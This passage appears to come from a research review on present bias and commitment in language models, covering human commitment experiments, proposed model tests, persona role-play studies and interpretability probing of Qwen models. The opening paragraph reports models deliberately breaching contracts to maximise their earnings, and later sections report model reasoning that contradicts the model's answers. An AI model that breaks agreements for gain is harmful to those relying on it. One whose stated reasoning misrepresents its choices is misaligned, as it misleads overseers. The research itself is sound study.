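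A model that breaks a contract when it becomes inconvenient hasn't necessarily changed its preferences, though the breach resembles abandoning a plan. The basic prompt told the models to maximise their own earnings, and a customer who wants only that will plan from the start to skip the last payment. Another model read the reasoning they wrote and classed 94 percent of customers' breaches and 56 percent of suppliers' as deliberate, but a deliberate breach could be either planned or a change of mind. The models also hadn't negotiated the contracts in this part of the experiment, so they had no earlier choice of their own to go back on. Asking models at signing whether they expect to keep the contract would help to distinguish a planned breach from a change of mind.

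### Why people turn commitment down

A model could refuse a restriction on itself and still be present-biased. People rarely pay much for commitment even when they would accept it for free, and Laibson's sophisticated agent turns down a deadline that costs almost nothing.

The arithmetic behind his example of a one-off task shows why. Suppose the effort costs between $0 and $40, with every value equally likely, and the agent learns each day's cost that morning. Each day of delay costs $5. A binding deadline on the first day forces the agent to accept that day's effort cost, which averages $20.

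Without a deadline, the agent does the task on the first day when the effort costs less than some cutoff c. The expected total cost is then

V = c/2 + 5 × (40/c − 1)

The first term is the average effort on the day the agent acts, and the second is the expected cost of delay. The agent acts when the effort is less than the discounted cost of waiting, so its cutoff satisfies c = β(5 + V). With β = 0.7, the cutoff is about $14.70 and the expected total cost is about $16. Without present bias, the cutoff would be $20 and the expected total cost $15.

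Present bias therefore costs this agent about $1, while the deadline would cost it $4, so the agent is right to refuse the deadline even though it knows that it procrastinates. A deadline would be more attractive if the effort hardly varied from day to day, but even then a small price can eliminate demand for it. Laibson finds that a price of $3.53 is enough for an agent that underestimates its bias, with a β of 0.7 and a forecast β̂ of 0.85.

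A test of demand for commitment should begin with a case where flexibility has no value and the restriction costs little or nothing. Otherwise, an agent could refuse the commitment because it has correctly weighed the loss of flexibility.

### Why people accept it

*Self Control and Commitment* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2015) found unusually high demand for commitment among 1,045 American adults. In the first of two experiments, participants divided $50, $100 or $500 between two accounts. One allowed withdrawals at any time after the first week, and the other restricted them until a date the participant chose, up to a year away. When both accounts paid 22 percent interest, someone with no self-control problem had no reason to use the restricted one.

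Each participant saw only one kind of restricted account. Participants put 39 percent of their money in it when early withdrawals carried a 10 percent penalty, 45 percent when the penalty was 20 percent, and 56 percent when the account banned early withdrawals. In a second experiment, some people could choose among the ordinary account, one with a 10 percent penalty, and one that banned early withdrawals. They put 34 percent of their money in the account with the ban and 16 percent in the one with the penalty.

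The preference for stricter accounts is better evidence of demand for commitment than the overall level of deposits. Participants might put some money in a restricted account because they want to please the researchers, or because its name, the "Goal Account", sounds sensible, but neither motive seems likely to grow stronger as the penalty rises. When the restricted account paid 23 percent interest, about 60 percent of the money went into it regardless of how strict it was. The higher rate probably attracted people who wanted the interest but disliked the restriction, which would offset the preference for strictness among the others.

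About half the participants in the second experiment received an ordinary account whatever they had asked for, which made it possible to see how people who wanted a restriction behaved without one. People who withdrew more money early had not asked for more commitment. This fits less neatly with the other results, although an early withdrawal can reflect an unexpected bill as well as weak self-control.

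Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested whether people who accept a restriction want it for self-control. They offered 1,248 gym members a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they visited often enough over the next four weeks. The conditional payment has no financial advantage, so choosing it looks like a way to force oneself to exercise. It was chosen by 64 percent of members when the minimum was 8 visits, 49 percent when it was 12, and 32 percent when it was 16.

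The researchers then offered people $80 if they visited the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted. About half of those who accepted a contract to exercise more also accepted one to exercise less, which makes no sense as a self-control strategy. Some people may like saying yes to offers, or may have assumed the researchers were offering something useful. Others may have misjudged what the contracts were worth.

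Random mistakes can produce a surprising amount of apparent demand. Suppose 5 percent of people want a contract and everyone has a 10 percent chance of choosing the wrong option. The share who choose the contract is

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

Nearly three times as many people accept the contract as want it. The mistakes don't cancel out, because far more people could accept it by mistake than could refuse it by mistake.

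Carrera and colleagues therefore also used a measure that can go up or down. Suppose a person expects to visit the gym eight times and is offered an extra $1 per visit. Someone with no self-control problem should value this at about $8, so someone who would pay $10 is probably paying partly for the extra visits the bonus will encourage. By this measure, people did on average want to change their own behaviour. They also underestimated how much help they needed, with an estimated β of 0.55 and a believed β of 0.84. But neither number was closely related to who accepted the contracts. People became less likely to accept a contract to exercise more after the researchers showed them their own past attendance and told them that members of the gym tended to overestimate their future visits.

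Accepting a contract doesn't mean it will work, either. In *Appointments* (2021), a study of HIV testing, 51 percent of men wanted a commitment device, but only 41 percent of those who signed up for one went to the clinic. John's *When Commitment Fails* shows in theory that commitment offers help fully sophisticated people but may harm partly sophisticated ones.

An agent with a β of 0.7 faces a future choice between $100 immediately and $120 a month later. When the time comes, it values the later payment at $84. A $10 penalty for taking the $100 won't stop it, because $90 is still more than $84, but a $20 penalty will, because it leaves only $80. A fully sophisticated agent would refuse the $10 penalty and accept the $20 one. An agent that wrongly believes its β is 0.8 expects to value the later payment at $96, so it thinks a $10 penalty will be enough. It accepts the penalty, takes the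 early money anyway and ends up with $90.

### Four measurements for a model

A test for a language model could combine the best features of these experiments. It should start with a model and a task in which lapses happen. GPT-5 would wait a month for an extra 45 cents on $100, so it has almost nothing to guard against in choices about money. The example here uses dollars, but points in a game would work equally well.

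On day 0, researchers would tell the model that on day 30 it will choose from three options: $50 on day 30, $100 on day 30, or $120 on day 60. The $50 option is included only to make a control possible. The researchers would then take four measurements.

1. **An advance choice.** The model states on day 0 which option it wants. If it wants the $100 even then, it is impatient, and a restriction would not help it to carry out its plan.
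2. **A forecast.** The model estimates how often it will take each option on day 30.
3. **A choice between menus.** The model chooses between keeping all three options and giving up the $100, at several prices.
4. **The later choice.** The model learns that it is now day 30 and picks from the options it still has.

A model's forecast of its own choices needs to be measured separately from those choices because a model's description of itself can differ from its behaviour. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports on a model trained to leave certain ingredients out of recipes. Training raised its compliance from 4 to 90 percent but lowered its score for naming its constraints when asked from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The model seems to be weak specifically at listing constraints on request, so it may do better on a question about one particular choice. *The Self-Execution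 Benchmark* (2025) tests how well 15 models anticipate their own behaviour and could provide a separate check of this ability.

The forecast also predicts what a restriction should be worth. An agent with a β of 0.7 and no other discounting values the $100 at $70 on day 0 and the $120 at $84. If it expects to take the $100 with probability f, then giving up that option is worth

84 − [70f + 84(1 − f)] = 14f

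A model that behaves like this agent and expects to lapse half the time should pay up to $7 for commitment on day 0. If it expects never to lapse and still pays $10, it cannot be paying to prevent a lapse. It might be paying to avoid temptation, as in the theory of menu choice, or making a mistake.

Charging a price matters because a model can accept a free restriction without valuing it. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) proves that when an agent can choose when to complete a task, it will never pay to make its possible payoffs worse if it believes itself to be time-consistent. An agent that foresees a self-control problem sometimes will. In one example, an agent with a severe present bias welcomes a tax on finishing a task, because the tax stops it from finishing too early for a poor reward. Some prices should be negative, so that the model receives money for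 accepting the restriction and mistakes can lower its measured valuation as well as raise it.

The experimenter has to enforce the restriction when the model makes its later choice. In some sessions, the experimenter should keep the full menu even if the model asked for the restriction, as Beshears and colleagues did with their participants, to see whether the model would have lapsed. Some prompts on day 30 should include the model's earlier answers and others should not, to test whether the model is just repeating them.

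An experimenter can start many sessions with a model from the same point, asking for the forecast in some and the menu choice in others, to test whether asking the model to predict a lapse makes it more likely to choose commitment. A person can't be tested this way because they can't answer the second question as though they had never heard the first.

### Controls for agreeableness, familiar stories and flexibility

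The most important control is an offer to give up the $50 instead of the $100, which is a useless restriction. Nobody who could have $100 on the same day would take $50, so removing the $50 doesn't affect the choice. It also doesn't reduce temptation in Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, where only the most tempting option on the menu affects how hard self-control is. The two offers can be worded identically except for one number. A language model that accepts both equally often is responding to the offer itself, not to which option it removes.

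Another version removes the better option, the $120. It serves the same purpose as the gym contracts for fewer visits. None of the agents described so far should pay even $1 for it, so a model that does is either confused or too agreeable.

The wording of the offer needs a control because models may recognise the experiment. In a transcript from *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model answered questions about 20 cents now or later and then explained its choices. It called the task a classic experiment, mentioned Laibson's research and said that it had estimated a plausible point for a person to switch. A model's explanation of its own answers may be wrong, but the risk described here is real. A prompt that mentions "temptation" or "commitment" could lead the model to draw on the story of Ulysses tied to the mast, in which accepting the restriction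 is wise. At least one version of the prompt should avoid both words and offer "list 1" and "list 2" in random order, with neither as the default.

Adding neutral text to a prompt can change what a model does. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) uses "commitment" in another sense, to mean settling on a way of reasoning before continuing. Some of its prompts for Llama 3.1 70B included an instruction to do this, and others included neutral filler of the same length. The instruction reduced the variation between repeated runs by 15 percent compared with the original prompt, but by 28 percent compared with the filler, because the filler had made the runs more varied. A test that offers a model a restriction should therefore include a comparison prompt of the same length without the offer.

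The last control makes flexibility valuable. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) points out that people who foresee temptation should want to bind themselves, while people who discount the future because it is uncertain should want to keep their options open. Offering both commitment and flexibility therefore helps show which motive explains a choice.

Suppose the model has a known chance q of facing a $100 bill on day 30, with an $80 late fee if it doesn't pay. Only the early $100 would cover the bill. For a sophisticated agent with a β of 0.7, giving up that option is now worth 14 − 56q dollars on day 0. The restriction is worth $14 when q is zero, nothing when q is 25 percent and minus $14 when q is 50 percent. An agent with no bias or discounting would pay up to 60q dollars to keep all its options. A model that accepts the restriction equally often at every q isn't weighing protection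 against flexibility.

### A worked example with invented results

Suppose researchers run 200 sessions for each kind of offer, and a model accepts the real restriction 60 percent of the time when it is free and the useless restriction 55 percent of the time. The difference of 5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it could easily be chance. Without the useless restriction for comparison, the 60 percent rate would look like strong demand for commitment, similar to the gym members' response to the 8-visit contract.

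The model may still have a demand for commitment. When the useless restriction is free, both menus are equally good, so an indifferent model might accept the restriction about half the time. Adding prices can reveal preferences that don't show up in responses to free offers. The table gives invented results for two models that respond identically to the free offers.

| Price on day 0 | Model A gives up the $100 | Model A gives up the $50 | Model B gives up the $100 | Model B gives up the $50 |
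|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 60% | 55% | 60% | 55% |
| $1 | 54% | 56% | 16% | 6% |
| $10 | 44% | 43% | 13% | 3% |
| $20 | 31% | 33% | 3% | 3% |

Model A responds to the price but not to what it is buying. It pays for the useless restriction as often as for the real one, so the 60 percent reflects a habit of accepting offers. Model B stops buying the useless restriction almost entirely once it costs $1, but it still buys the real one in 16 percent of sessions. If a share w of sessions involves a real wish for the restriction, and the rest accept at the same rate as for the useless one, then

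0.16 = w + (1 − w) × 0.06

This gives a w of about 0.11. The free offers also fit this value, since 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.55 is about 0.60, but 200 sessions per offer were too few to distinguish w from zero. Model B's extra demand also disappears between $10 and $20, as expected for an agent that values the restriction at $14.

The other measurements would show whether this is demand for commitment in the strict sense. Suppose Model B buys the restriction mostly in sessions where it predicts that it will take the $100, and it does take the $100 when the full menu stays in place. Its purchases are then consistent with foreseeing its own lapses. If it predicts that it will wait, and does wait, but still buys the restriction, temptation in the menu sense is a better explanation. If the extra demand disappears when the offer says "list 1" and "list 2", the model was probably responding to a familiar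 story about self-control.

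## Models playing the part of impatient people

Researchers can make a model act impatient by asking it to. In the 20-step marshmallow game, describing the agent as a child made it far more likely to eat early. Other teams have asked models to play impatient people, often because they want cheap substitutes for human subjects. A short description can greatly change how patient a model appears, which makes it harder to tell how patient the model is when the prompt doesn't describe anyone.

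### Homo silicus

Economists often reason about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who always chooses rationally. They give this person money, preferences and information, then work out what that person would do. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, propose using a language model in the same way and call it *Homo silicus*. Horton's working paper first appeared in April 2023 with experiments on GPT-3, and the February 2026 revision uses dozens of newer models.

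Horton and colleagues claim that language models are implicit computational models of humans. Language models have learned from people's accounts of shopping, haggling and weighing job offers, and from most published social science, and developers have trained them to respond to prompts much as a person would. A researcher can therefore describe a person and a situation to a model and treat its answer as a prediction of what that person would do.

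They compare the method to economic theory, which suggests hypotheses that someone must then test on real subjects, and they don't claim that such answers are evidence about people. They regard how models themselves behave as a separate and worthwhile question, but they don't set out to study it.

None of the paper's five main experiments concerns time:

- GPT-4 played characters from socialist to libertarian and judged whether a shop could fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. Right-leaning characters were more tolerant, and larger rises seemed less fair.
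- Four models divided money with another player. When told to care only about fairness, the total or their own payoff, they nearly always chose accordingly.
- Five models divided a road safety budget and tended to favour whichever split the prompt presented as the current one.
- Five models put a value on gambles, and on certain payments equal to the average of each gamble.
- Models acting as employers chose slightly more experienced dishwashers when a minimum wage applied.

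The experiment on gambles comes closest to the questions about delay. People tend to overvalue a small chance of winning and undervalue a large one. The economist Ryan Oprea found that they make similar errors when the payment is certain and they only have to work out an average. The stronger models mostly gave the correct value, but when the prompt told them they were very bad at maths, they made errors like people's, whether or not the payment involved risk. Researchers could give models the same instruction in questions about delayed payments. If a model discounted exponentially by default and hyperbolically when told it was bad at maths, the hyperbolic discounting would reflect what the model has learned about how people miscalculate.

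Since models are trained on text about many of these experiments, they might be repeating published results. Horton and colleagues reply that models with no assigned character shared money quite differently from the original human subjects, even though the original paper was almost certainly in their training data. They also reran the snow shovel question in ten other languages, with ten new stories, and with ten more that GPT-4 wrote to make people answer differently. In the new stories, left-leaning characters never judged a price rise fairer than right-leaning ones did. The test would be more convincing if GPT-4, the model under test, had not also written the hard cases.

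Their other reply is that memorising can be useful. A student who memorises a definition, rather than the answer to one exam question, can apply it to new questions. Similarly, if the published theory is right, a model that applies it will predict people well. This is a reasonable defence of models as forecasting tools, but it doesn't help establish whether a model is itself present-biased. A model that had learned the hyperbolic formula from textbooks and applied it to every new pair of payments would make an excellent *Homo silicus*, but its preference reversals wouldn't be evidence that immediate rewards have any special pull on it.

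Horton and colleagues recommend basing characters on theory and mixing them to match human data. For GPT-4o, the best match to people's choices in simple sharing games was 53 percent selfish characters, 37 percent who cared about the total and 10 percent who cared about fairness. In more complicated games, such mixtures had about half the squared error of models given no character, equivalent to a typical error of about 31 percentage points instead of 43.

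Suppose a researcher has a model play a crowd of characters to reproduce how people choose between earlier and later payments. Say 60 percent of people take $100 today over $120 in a month, and 30 percent take the $100 when both payments are a year further off. A crowd of 40 percent patient, 30 percent impatient and 30 percent present-biased characters would match both figures. But the researcher would have chosen those shares to fit the human data, so the crowd's preference reversals would not be a discovery about the model.

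### A student with a deadline

In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) studied impatience by telling GPT-4 to impersonate a student who loves films and has a grade average of 1, 3 or 4.5. The student has four days to write a report. Writing it takes a day and means missing that day's film, and the films get better each day. GPT-4 completed a sentence stating the day the student writes the report. Across ten answers for each grade average, students with higher averages wrote the report on the first day more often.

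The task is a version of an example by O'Donoghue and Rabin. Coletta and colleagues set the loss from missing each film at 1, 2, 4 and 7, so a patient student writes on day 1 and misses only the worst film. Suppose instead that the student has a β of 0.4 and does no other discounting. Writing today means a loss of 1, while the loss from writing tomorrow seems to be only 0.4 × 2, or 0.8, so a naive student plans to write tomorrow. The same thing happens on day 2 (2 against 1.6) and day 3 (4 against 2.8), so the student writes on day 4 and misses the best film.

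A sophisticated student with the same β writes the report on day 2. This student knows that putting it off then would mean writing it on day 4, which seems worse (0.4 × 7 = 2.8) than writing it at once (2).

GPT-4 named a single day in advance. Asked for a plan on day 1, the naive student would say day 2, because procrastinators of this kind don't foresee that they will keep putting things off. An onlooker would predict day 4. The prompt invited a prediction by asking about "the student" in the third person, so GPT-4's answers are better read as predictions about a character than as delays of its own. The prompt also explained that grades measure commitment to academic work, which largely gives away the expected pattern.

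With ten days to write the report, students with lower grades were still more likely to leave it until the last day, but the trend for the first day disappeared. Coletta and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 has trouble reasoning over longer periods.

### A child offered a sweet

In the same study, GPT-4 played a child called Janice, who could have one sweet now or wait for two. The table shows how often she waited in ten answers at each age.

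| Janice's age | Two-hour wait | 15-minute wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

The main experiment used a two-hour wait, although Coletta and colleagues give 15 minutes as the usual wait in the human version. When the wait was shortened to 15 minutes, the model playing a three-year-old went from mostly taking the sweet to mostly waiting. With ten answers in each condition, a gap that large would appear by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

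Adults have good reason to be more willing to wait when the wait is shorter, but Coletta and colleagues doubt that a two-year-old can tell 15 minutes from two hours. They wonder whether GPT-4 is too rational to play a child that young. They also suggest that preferences may have changed in the 50 years since the original experiments. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4 combined what it had learned about small children with an adult's understanding of time.

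To check whether GPT-4 was just repeating the famous result, the researchers changed the story. The five-year-old refused to wait two years for a second sweet, or two hours for two bitter melons instead of a sweet, which suggests that GPT-4 was doing more than repeating the result. Other answers were stranger, such as Janice being willing to wait two months for an extra sweet. When the prompt said she disliked bitter tastes and offered her one bitter melon now or two later, she waited for two in the hope of trading them for something sweet.

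### Training a second agent on the answers

Coletta and colleagues then used GPT-4's answers to train a second agent, a small neural network with three layers. They turned each answer into a pair: the situation (s) and the action GPT-4 chose. For each situation, they calculated how often GPT-4 chose each action, h(s), and compared this with the network's own probabilities, n(s). Training adjusted the network to reduce the squared difference

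loss = ‖h(s) − n(s)‖²

The network learns to copy GPT-4's answers, a method called imitation learning. If GPT-4 chose to wait in two out of ten answers while playing a three-year-old, the network would learn to wait about 20 percent of the time.

The more common method, reinforcement learning, trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can. Its standard algorithms assume exponential discounting, so they can't easily produce preference reversals. An agent that Coletta and colleagues trained always waited for two sweets until they lowered its discount factor to 0.3, which makes two sweets one step later worth only 0.6 of a sweet now. It then took the single sweet. But nobody knows which discount factor corresponds to a three-year-old, and copying GPT-4's answers avoids having to choose one.

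The network that learned from GPT-4 only reproduces how often a character in a story waited and does not discount anything. An observer who saw only its choices could still call it impatient and fit a discount factor to them, even though its training involved no preference for getting sweets sooner.

### Telling a model to think about the future

Other researchers have tried to change models' patience with a direct instruction. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* reports a test in which 12 models saw a list of eight choices between a payment in one week and a payment in four weeks. The later payment was always 20 cents, while the sooner one fell from 20 cents in the first choice to 13 cents in the eighth. Each model gave the number of the first choice in which it would wait. Both payments lie in the future, so β drops out of the comparison and the task can't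 measure present bias.

The researchers converted these numbers into discount factors. They define manipulability as a model's average factor when told to be future-oriented minus its average when told to be present-oriented. It can be at most 0.33, because the lowest possible factor is 0.62 and the highest is 0.95.

Even the most patient score on this scale, a factor of 0.95, means that money loses 5 percent of its value over the three extra weeks, which compounds to a rate of about 140 percent a year. The scale's one-cent steps are also too coarse to separate models with very different rates. GPT-5, at about 5 percent a year, and the GPT-4 of 2023, at 119 percent, would both get a score of 0.95 because both would give up 19 cents to get 20 three weeks later.

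Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini, both reasoning models, came close to the maximum. They also became more patient when told to play a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine living through a disaster. Telling them they lived in Iran, the United States or Europe had no clear effect. Of the other models, Grok-3 and Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer every time, while Llama 3.1 8B's answers varied widely.

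GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented. The researchers conclude that it misunderstood the instruction, but the answer format may also have confused it. A patient chooser has to give a low number, because waiting earns least in the early questions. A model that must answer immediately with a single number could easily associate "future" with a later question. Reasoning models have a chance to work out how the questions are ordered before answering.

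One of DeepSeek's models mentioned Laibson's research when asked to explain its answer. It had chosen to start waiting at question 7, where the sooner payment is 14 cents. When asked again, it chose question 5 and described both answers as plausible for a person. Its explanation was flawed. It described the step from 14 to 20 cents as an increase of about 30 percent, when it is 43 percent. It also wrote that people are impatient about immediate rewards and more patient when both rewards are in the future, but both rewards here were in the future, so the research supported a more patient answer. The explanation is still consistent with the simplest reading of the result, that the model guessed what a person would say.

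### The heroin user who waited 117 days

Rios-Sialer and colleagues had their two small Qwen models answer the Kirby questionnaire again, this time in the role of a heroin user. Heroin patients are an obvious choice because they had been asked the same questions in earlier research.

| Chooser | k without heroin use | k with heroin use |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.0041 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.0025 |
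| People | 0.013 | 0.025 |

Playing a heroin user raised the discount rate k about 1.6-fold in both models, not far from the twofold difference between the human groups. But the models' values of k were far from the human ones. Qwen3-4B playing a heroin user appeared about three times as patient as people who don't use heroin.

The ratios also stopped matching when the researchers varied the later sum to find where each model changed its answer. Qwen3-4B's median k still rose, from 0.018 to 0.033. Qwen3-8B's fell from 0.057 to 0.002, although it had a switching point on only eight or nine of the 27 questions.

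Reasoning in writing made the two models' choices differ more. Qwen3-4B took the early money almost regardless of the alternative, even choosing $20 today over $400 in a week. Qwen3-8B chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions and often wrote about recovery and building better habits. It seems to have drawn on stories about patients in treatment, which center on self-control, rather than on data about how heroin users choose.

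In one case, Qwen3-8B chose to wait 117 days for $54 rather than take it at once, writing that the delay "might help with impulse control". Rios-Sialer and colleagues call this economically irrational because waiting brings no benefit. But a person who feared spending the money on drugs could have a good reason to keep it out of reach, just as savers in Beshears and colleagues' experiment chose restricted accounts that paid no extra interest. This answer is the closest these role-plays come to showing demand for commitment, but it is weak evidence because the role supplied the self-control problem and the researchers did not set out to offer a commitment. On another question, the same model in the same role took $69 over $1,380 in 91 days, and gave both buying drugs and avoiding relapse as reasons.

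The models' written reasoning did not always match their answers. Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose $280 in 19 days. On another question, it switched from taking the money now to waiting when the later sum rose from $924 to $925, but it gave almost the same argument for taking the money now both times. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that these models are poor simulators of human time preferences.

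### Critics and defenders of simulated subjects

The problem extends well beyond questions about time. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 human experiments, none of them about delay, and had ten models simulate the participants. When the human participants had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite effect. Among the simulated effects in the right direction, 54 percent were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect.

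Telling a model to act as a human participant improved agreement on 15 of 45 hypotheses and worsened it on another 15. Adding details such as age and occupation helped slightly on average, while adding a life story made no difference on average. Liu and colleagues cite *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, by Gao and colleagues (2025), as earlier evidence that simulated people do not fully match real ones.

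Horton and colleagues, who have a financial interest in the platform that hosts their simulations, accept part of this criticism. They warn that a social label alone can produce a caricature and prefer characters built from an economic theory. The 12-experiment test included no such characters, so it doesn't refute their method. They add that trained social scientists are surprisingly bad at predicting experimental results, so a simulation could be useful without being very accurate.

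"A two-year-old" and "a heroin user" are labels of the kind they warn about. A theory-based prompt would instead tell the model to value everything that arrives later at, say, 70 percent of its stated worth. A model that followed this instruction might predict people's choices better. It would also show textbook present bias, but with a β that the researcher had chosen.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, distinguish between using simulated subjects to support claims about people, which requires showing that the subjects resemble them, and using them to study AI behaviour, where a mismatch can be as informative as a match. They recommend using simulated subjects to try out a study before running it on people, not to replace human evidence. By this standard, the heroin role-play failed as a simulation of patients, but it still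 showed that two models from the same family can respond to the same role in opposite ways.

### When the prompt assigns no role

These experiments show that some models can act impatiently when asked to, but not how a model chooses without such a request. If a model can play both a finance minister and a disaster victim, its usual level of patience could fall anywhere in the range those roles cover.

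Leaving the role out of the prompt may not solve the problem, because developers train models to act as helpful assistants, and the assistant may itself be a role with its own typical attitude to money. When told to act as an AI, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini gave patient answers. But one DeepSeek model's explanation of its choice described simulating a person. Different prompts may therefore lead models to answer as a careful adviser or as a typical survey respondent.

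GPT-4 answered as a survey participant and GPT-5 chose for a user, so some of the gap between their discount rates may come from the difference in roles.

Researchers could test for this by asking about the same near and distant payments with no instruction and with the instructions "answer as an AI", "answer as a typical person" and "choose for a user". Suppose that a model reversed its preference in 40 percent of sessions with no instruction, 42 percent when told to answer as a typical person and 2 percent when told to answer as an AI. This would suggest that, without an instruction, it had treated the question as a survey and answered as a human respondent would. If it reversed about 40 percent of the time in all four conditions, role-play would be a much less likely explanation.

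## Evidence from inside the models and from their training

A model that chooses $100 today over a larger sum later could be copying survey respondents, allowing for risk or weighing one motive against another, and its answers may look the same in all three cases. Researchers with access to a model's internal computations can study how it reaches an answer or alter the process. Others train small models, so they know exactly what those models learned from. So far, this work has revealed more about how models represent time than about why a model would be impatient.

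### Probing, patching and steering

A language model turns each piece of text it reads into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer adjusts the lists, partly through attention, which copies information from earlier pieces of text. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next piece. These lists are the model's internal activity, and they differ from prompt to prompt.

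Probing tests whether a model's internal activity contains a particular kind of information. Researchers record this activity on two kinds of text and fit a simple formula that uses it to tell the texts apart. If the formula also works on new texts, the activity contains the information, though the model may not use it.

Patching tests whether a part of the model affects its choice. Researchers run the model on two prompts that lead to different choices, copy one part's activity from the first run into the second, and see how far the choice moves. Suppose the model's score for the early payment minus its score for the late one is 4 on the first prompt and −6 on the second. If the copied activity raises the second figure to 1, it has restored

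(1 − (−6)) / (4 − (−6)) = 0.7

or 70 percent of the difference.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding the same list of numbers, called a direction, to its activity on every prompt. Researchers often calculate the direction by subtracting the average activity on one kind of text from the average on another. The direction may also include differences they did not intend, such as a more formal tone.

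### Where a small model settles its choice

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used all three methods on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the newer version of Qwen3-4B that often chose whichever payment came first in the list. The model has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. It never writes out reasoning before answering, which makes it easier to match up two runs piece by piece.

The probe was built from pairs of answers, one short-term and one long-term in outlook, that avoided words about time. In one pair, the first answer said that an organisation should focus on "firefighting and troubleshooting", and the second said it should focus on "culture-building and capability development". The probe distinguished short-term from long-term answers using the activity at layer 26, with 99.2 percent accuracy on pairs not used to train it. With randomly shuffled labels, it did no better than chance.

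This shows that the model represents the difference between the answers, but not which one it prefers. The researchers attached each answer to the question themselves, so the probe was classifying text the model had just read. Accuracy was already about 80 percent at layer 0, which suggests that individual words reveal much of the difference.

Patching gives more direct evidence about the choice itself. The prompts asked the head of a household to pick an investment, for example $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years, and most set a deadline. Across 71 pairs of prompts, replacing the attention activity in layer 24 with activity from the other prompt's run had the largest effect, removing about 56 percent of the difference between the two choices.

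Rios-Sialer and colleagues combined several methods to trace time preference to layers 17 to 35, more than half of the model's layers. These layers are also involved in other tasks, so they aren't a dedicated centre for patience. Attention in layer 24 mattered when the model had to identify whether cooking dinner or becoming a top chef was the short-term goal, a task that involves no choice between rewards. From layers 19 to 31, a probe could detect with about 95 percent accuracy whether a chain of calculations contained a mistake.

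The researchers repeated the patching on nine Qwen3 models of different sizes. In all nine, patching attention had its largest effect about 60 to 70 percent of the way through the layers, but it restored much less of the difference in the larger models.

Most of this evidence concerns deadlines, not impatience. In one pair that the researchers examined closely, the prompts differed only in a sentence setting a deadline of eight months. The model chose $20,000 with the deadline and $500,000 without it. Only the $20,000 could arrive in time, so the switch doesn't indicate impatience. Of the 71 pairs, 57 stated a deadline in both prompts and only ten stated none. In those ten, the effect came mainly from attention in layers 21 and 22. These ten pairs are the best evidence about the model's own preference, but they are very few.

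### The start of the assistant's turn

A chat model's prompt contains markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Rios-Sialer and colleagues plotted the model's activity at these markers for 4,588 prompts. At the marker that closes the user's turn, the prompts lined up by deadline, from seconds to centuries, but prompts that led to early choices overlapped with those that led to late ones. Three tokens later, at the word "assistant", the two groups had separated. The researchers conclude that attention turns a graded representation of time into a choice between two options at this point.

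The plots reduce 2,560 numbers to two or three, and the researchers describe them as illustrations, not formal tests. At the line break after "assistant", the plots separate early from late choices even at layer 0, which complicates the conclusion. Layer 0 can draw only on the words of the prompt, so the separation there must come from wording that predicts the choice, most likely the deadline. This problem doesn't affect the patching results, because patching changed the choice directly.

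### Steering towards the long term

To steer the model, Rios-Sialer and colleagues subtracted its average activity on short-term answers from its average activity on long-term ones. They added the result at different layers and strengths, then tested the model on 20 new questions whose answers did mention time. One question from the same collection is whether innovation should aim for products that can ship this quarter or technologies that will matter in 20 years.

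The score S was the average log-probability of each piece of the long-term answer minus the same average for the short-term answer. The strongest effect, at layer 22, raised S from 0.17 to 1.39. The relative odds of the long-term answer therefore rose by a factor of

exp(1.39 − 0.17) ≈ 3.4

A change of that size would raise a 50 percent chance to about 77 percent. But S is an average over pieces of text, so the model's chance of choosing the whole answer could change by a different amount.

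Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, although the probe was most accurate at layer 26. The patching results suggest that steering at layer 26 comes too late because the model's choice is mostly determined by then.

Steering also changed what the model wrote. When asked what a team facing a major challenge should focus on, it wrote about resilience and shared purpose if steered towards the long term, and about immediate communication and deadlines if steered towards the short term. Steering that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to produce such opposite effects, though somewhat stronger steering did make its text incoherent.

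It is less clear that steering made the model more patient. The steering direction came from texts on topics such as firefighting and culture-building, so it may just make the model favor strategic language. The researchers did not report how steering changed the model's discount rate, and even a lower rate would not show whether steering had reduced present bias.

### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

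While playing a heroin user, the hybrid version of Qwen3-4B, which can write out its reasoning, gave reasons for taking the early money on at least two questions but then chose to wait.

These answers reverse the usual account of self-control, in which a person argues for patience and then gives in, though they might suggest an inner conflict.

Random sampling can't explain the contradictions, because the researchers had the model pick the most likely next token every time. Under that rule, though, a tiny change in probability can reverse an answer, such as when the probability of "later" rises from 49.9 to 50.1 percent.

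The payment amounts suggest a simple explanation. On both questions, the later payment was about 20 times the earlier one ($280 against $14, and $925 against $47), at or near the top of the range tested. The written reasoning repeated stock phrases about immediate needs and did not take this into account. But when the model writes its final word, it can draw on the original question as well as on its reasoning, so the much larger payment may have led it to choose waiting. Rios-Sialer and colleagues likewise suggest that the answer is partly decoupled from the reasoning. On the question where one extra dollar changed the answer, the reasoning also differed by a few words, which could have caused the change.

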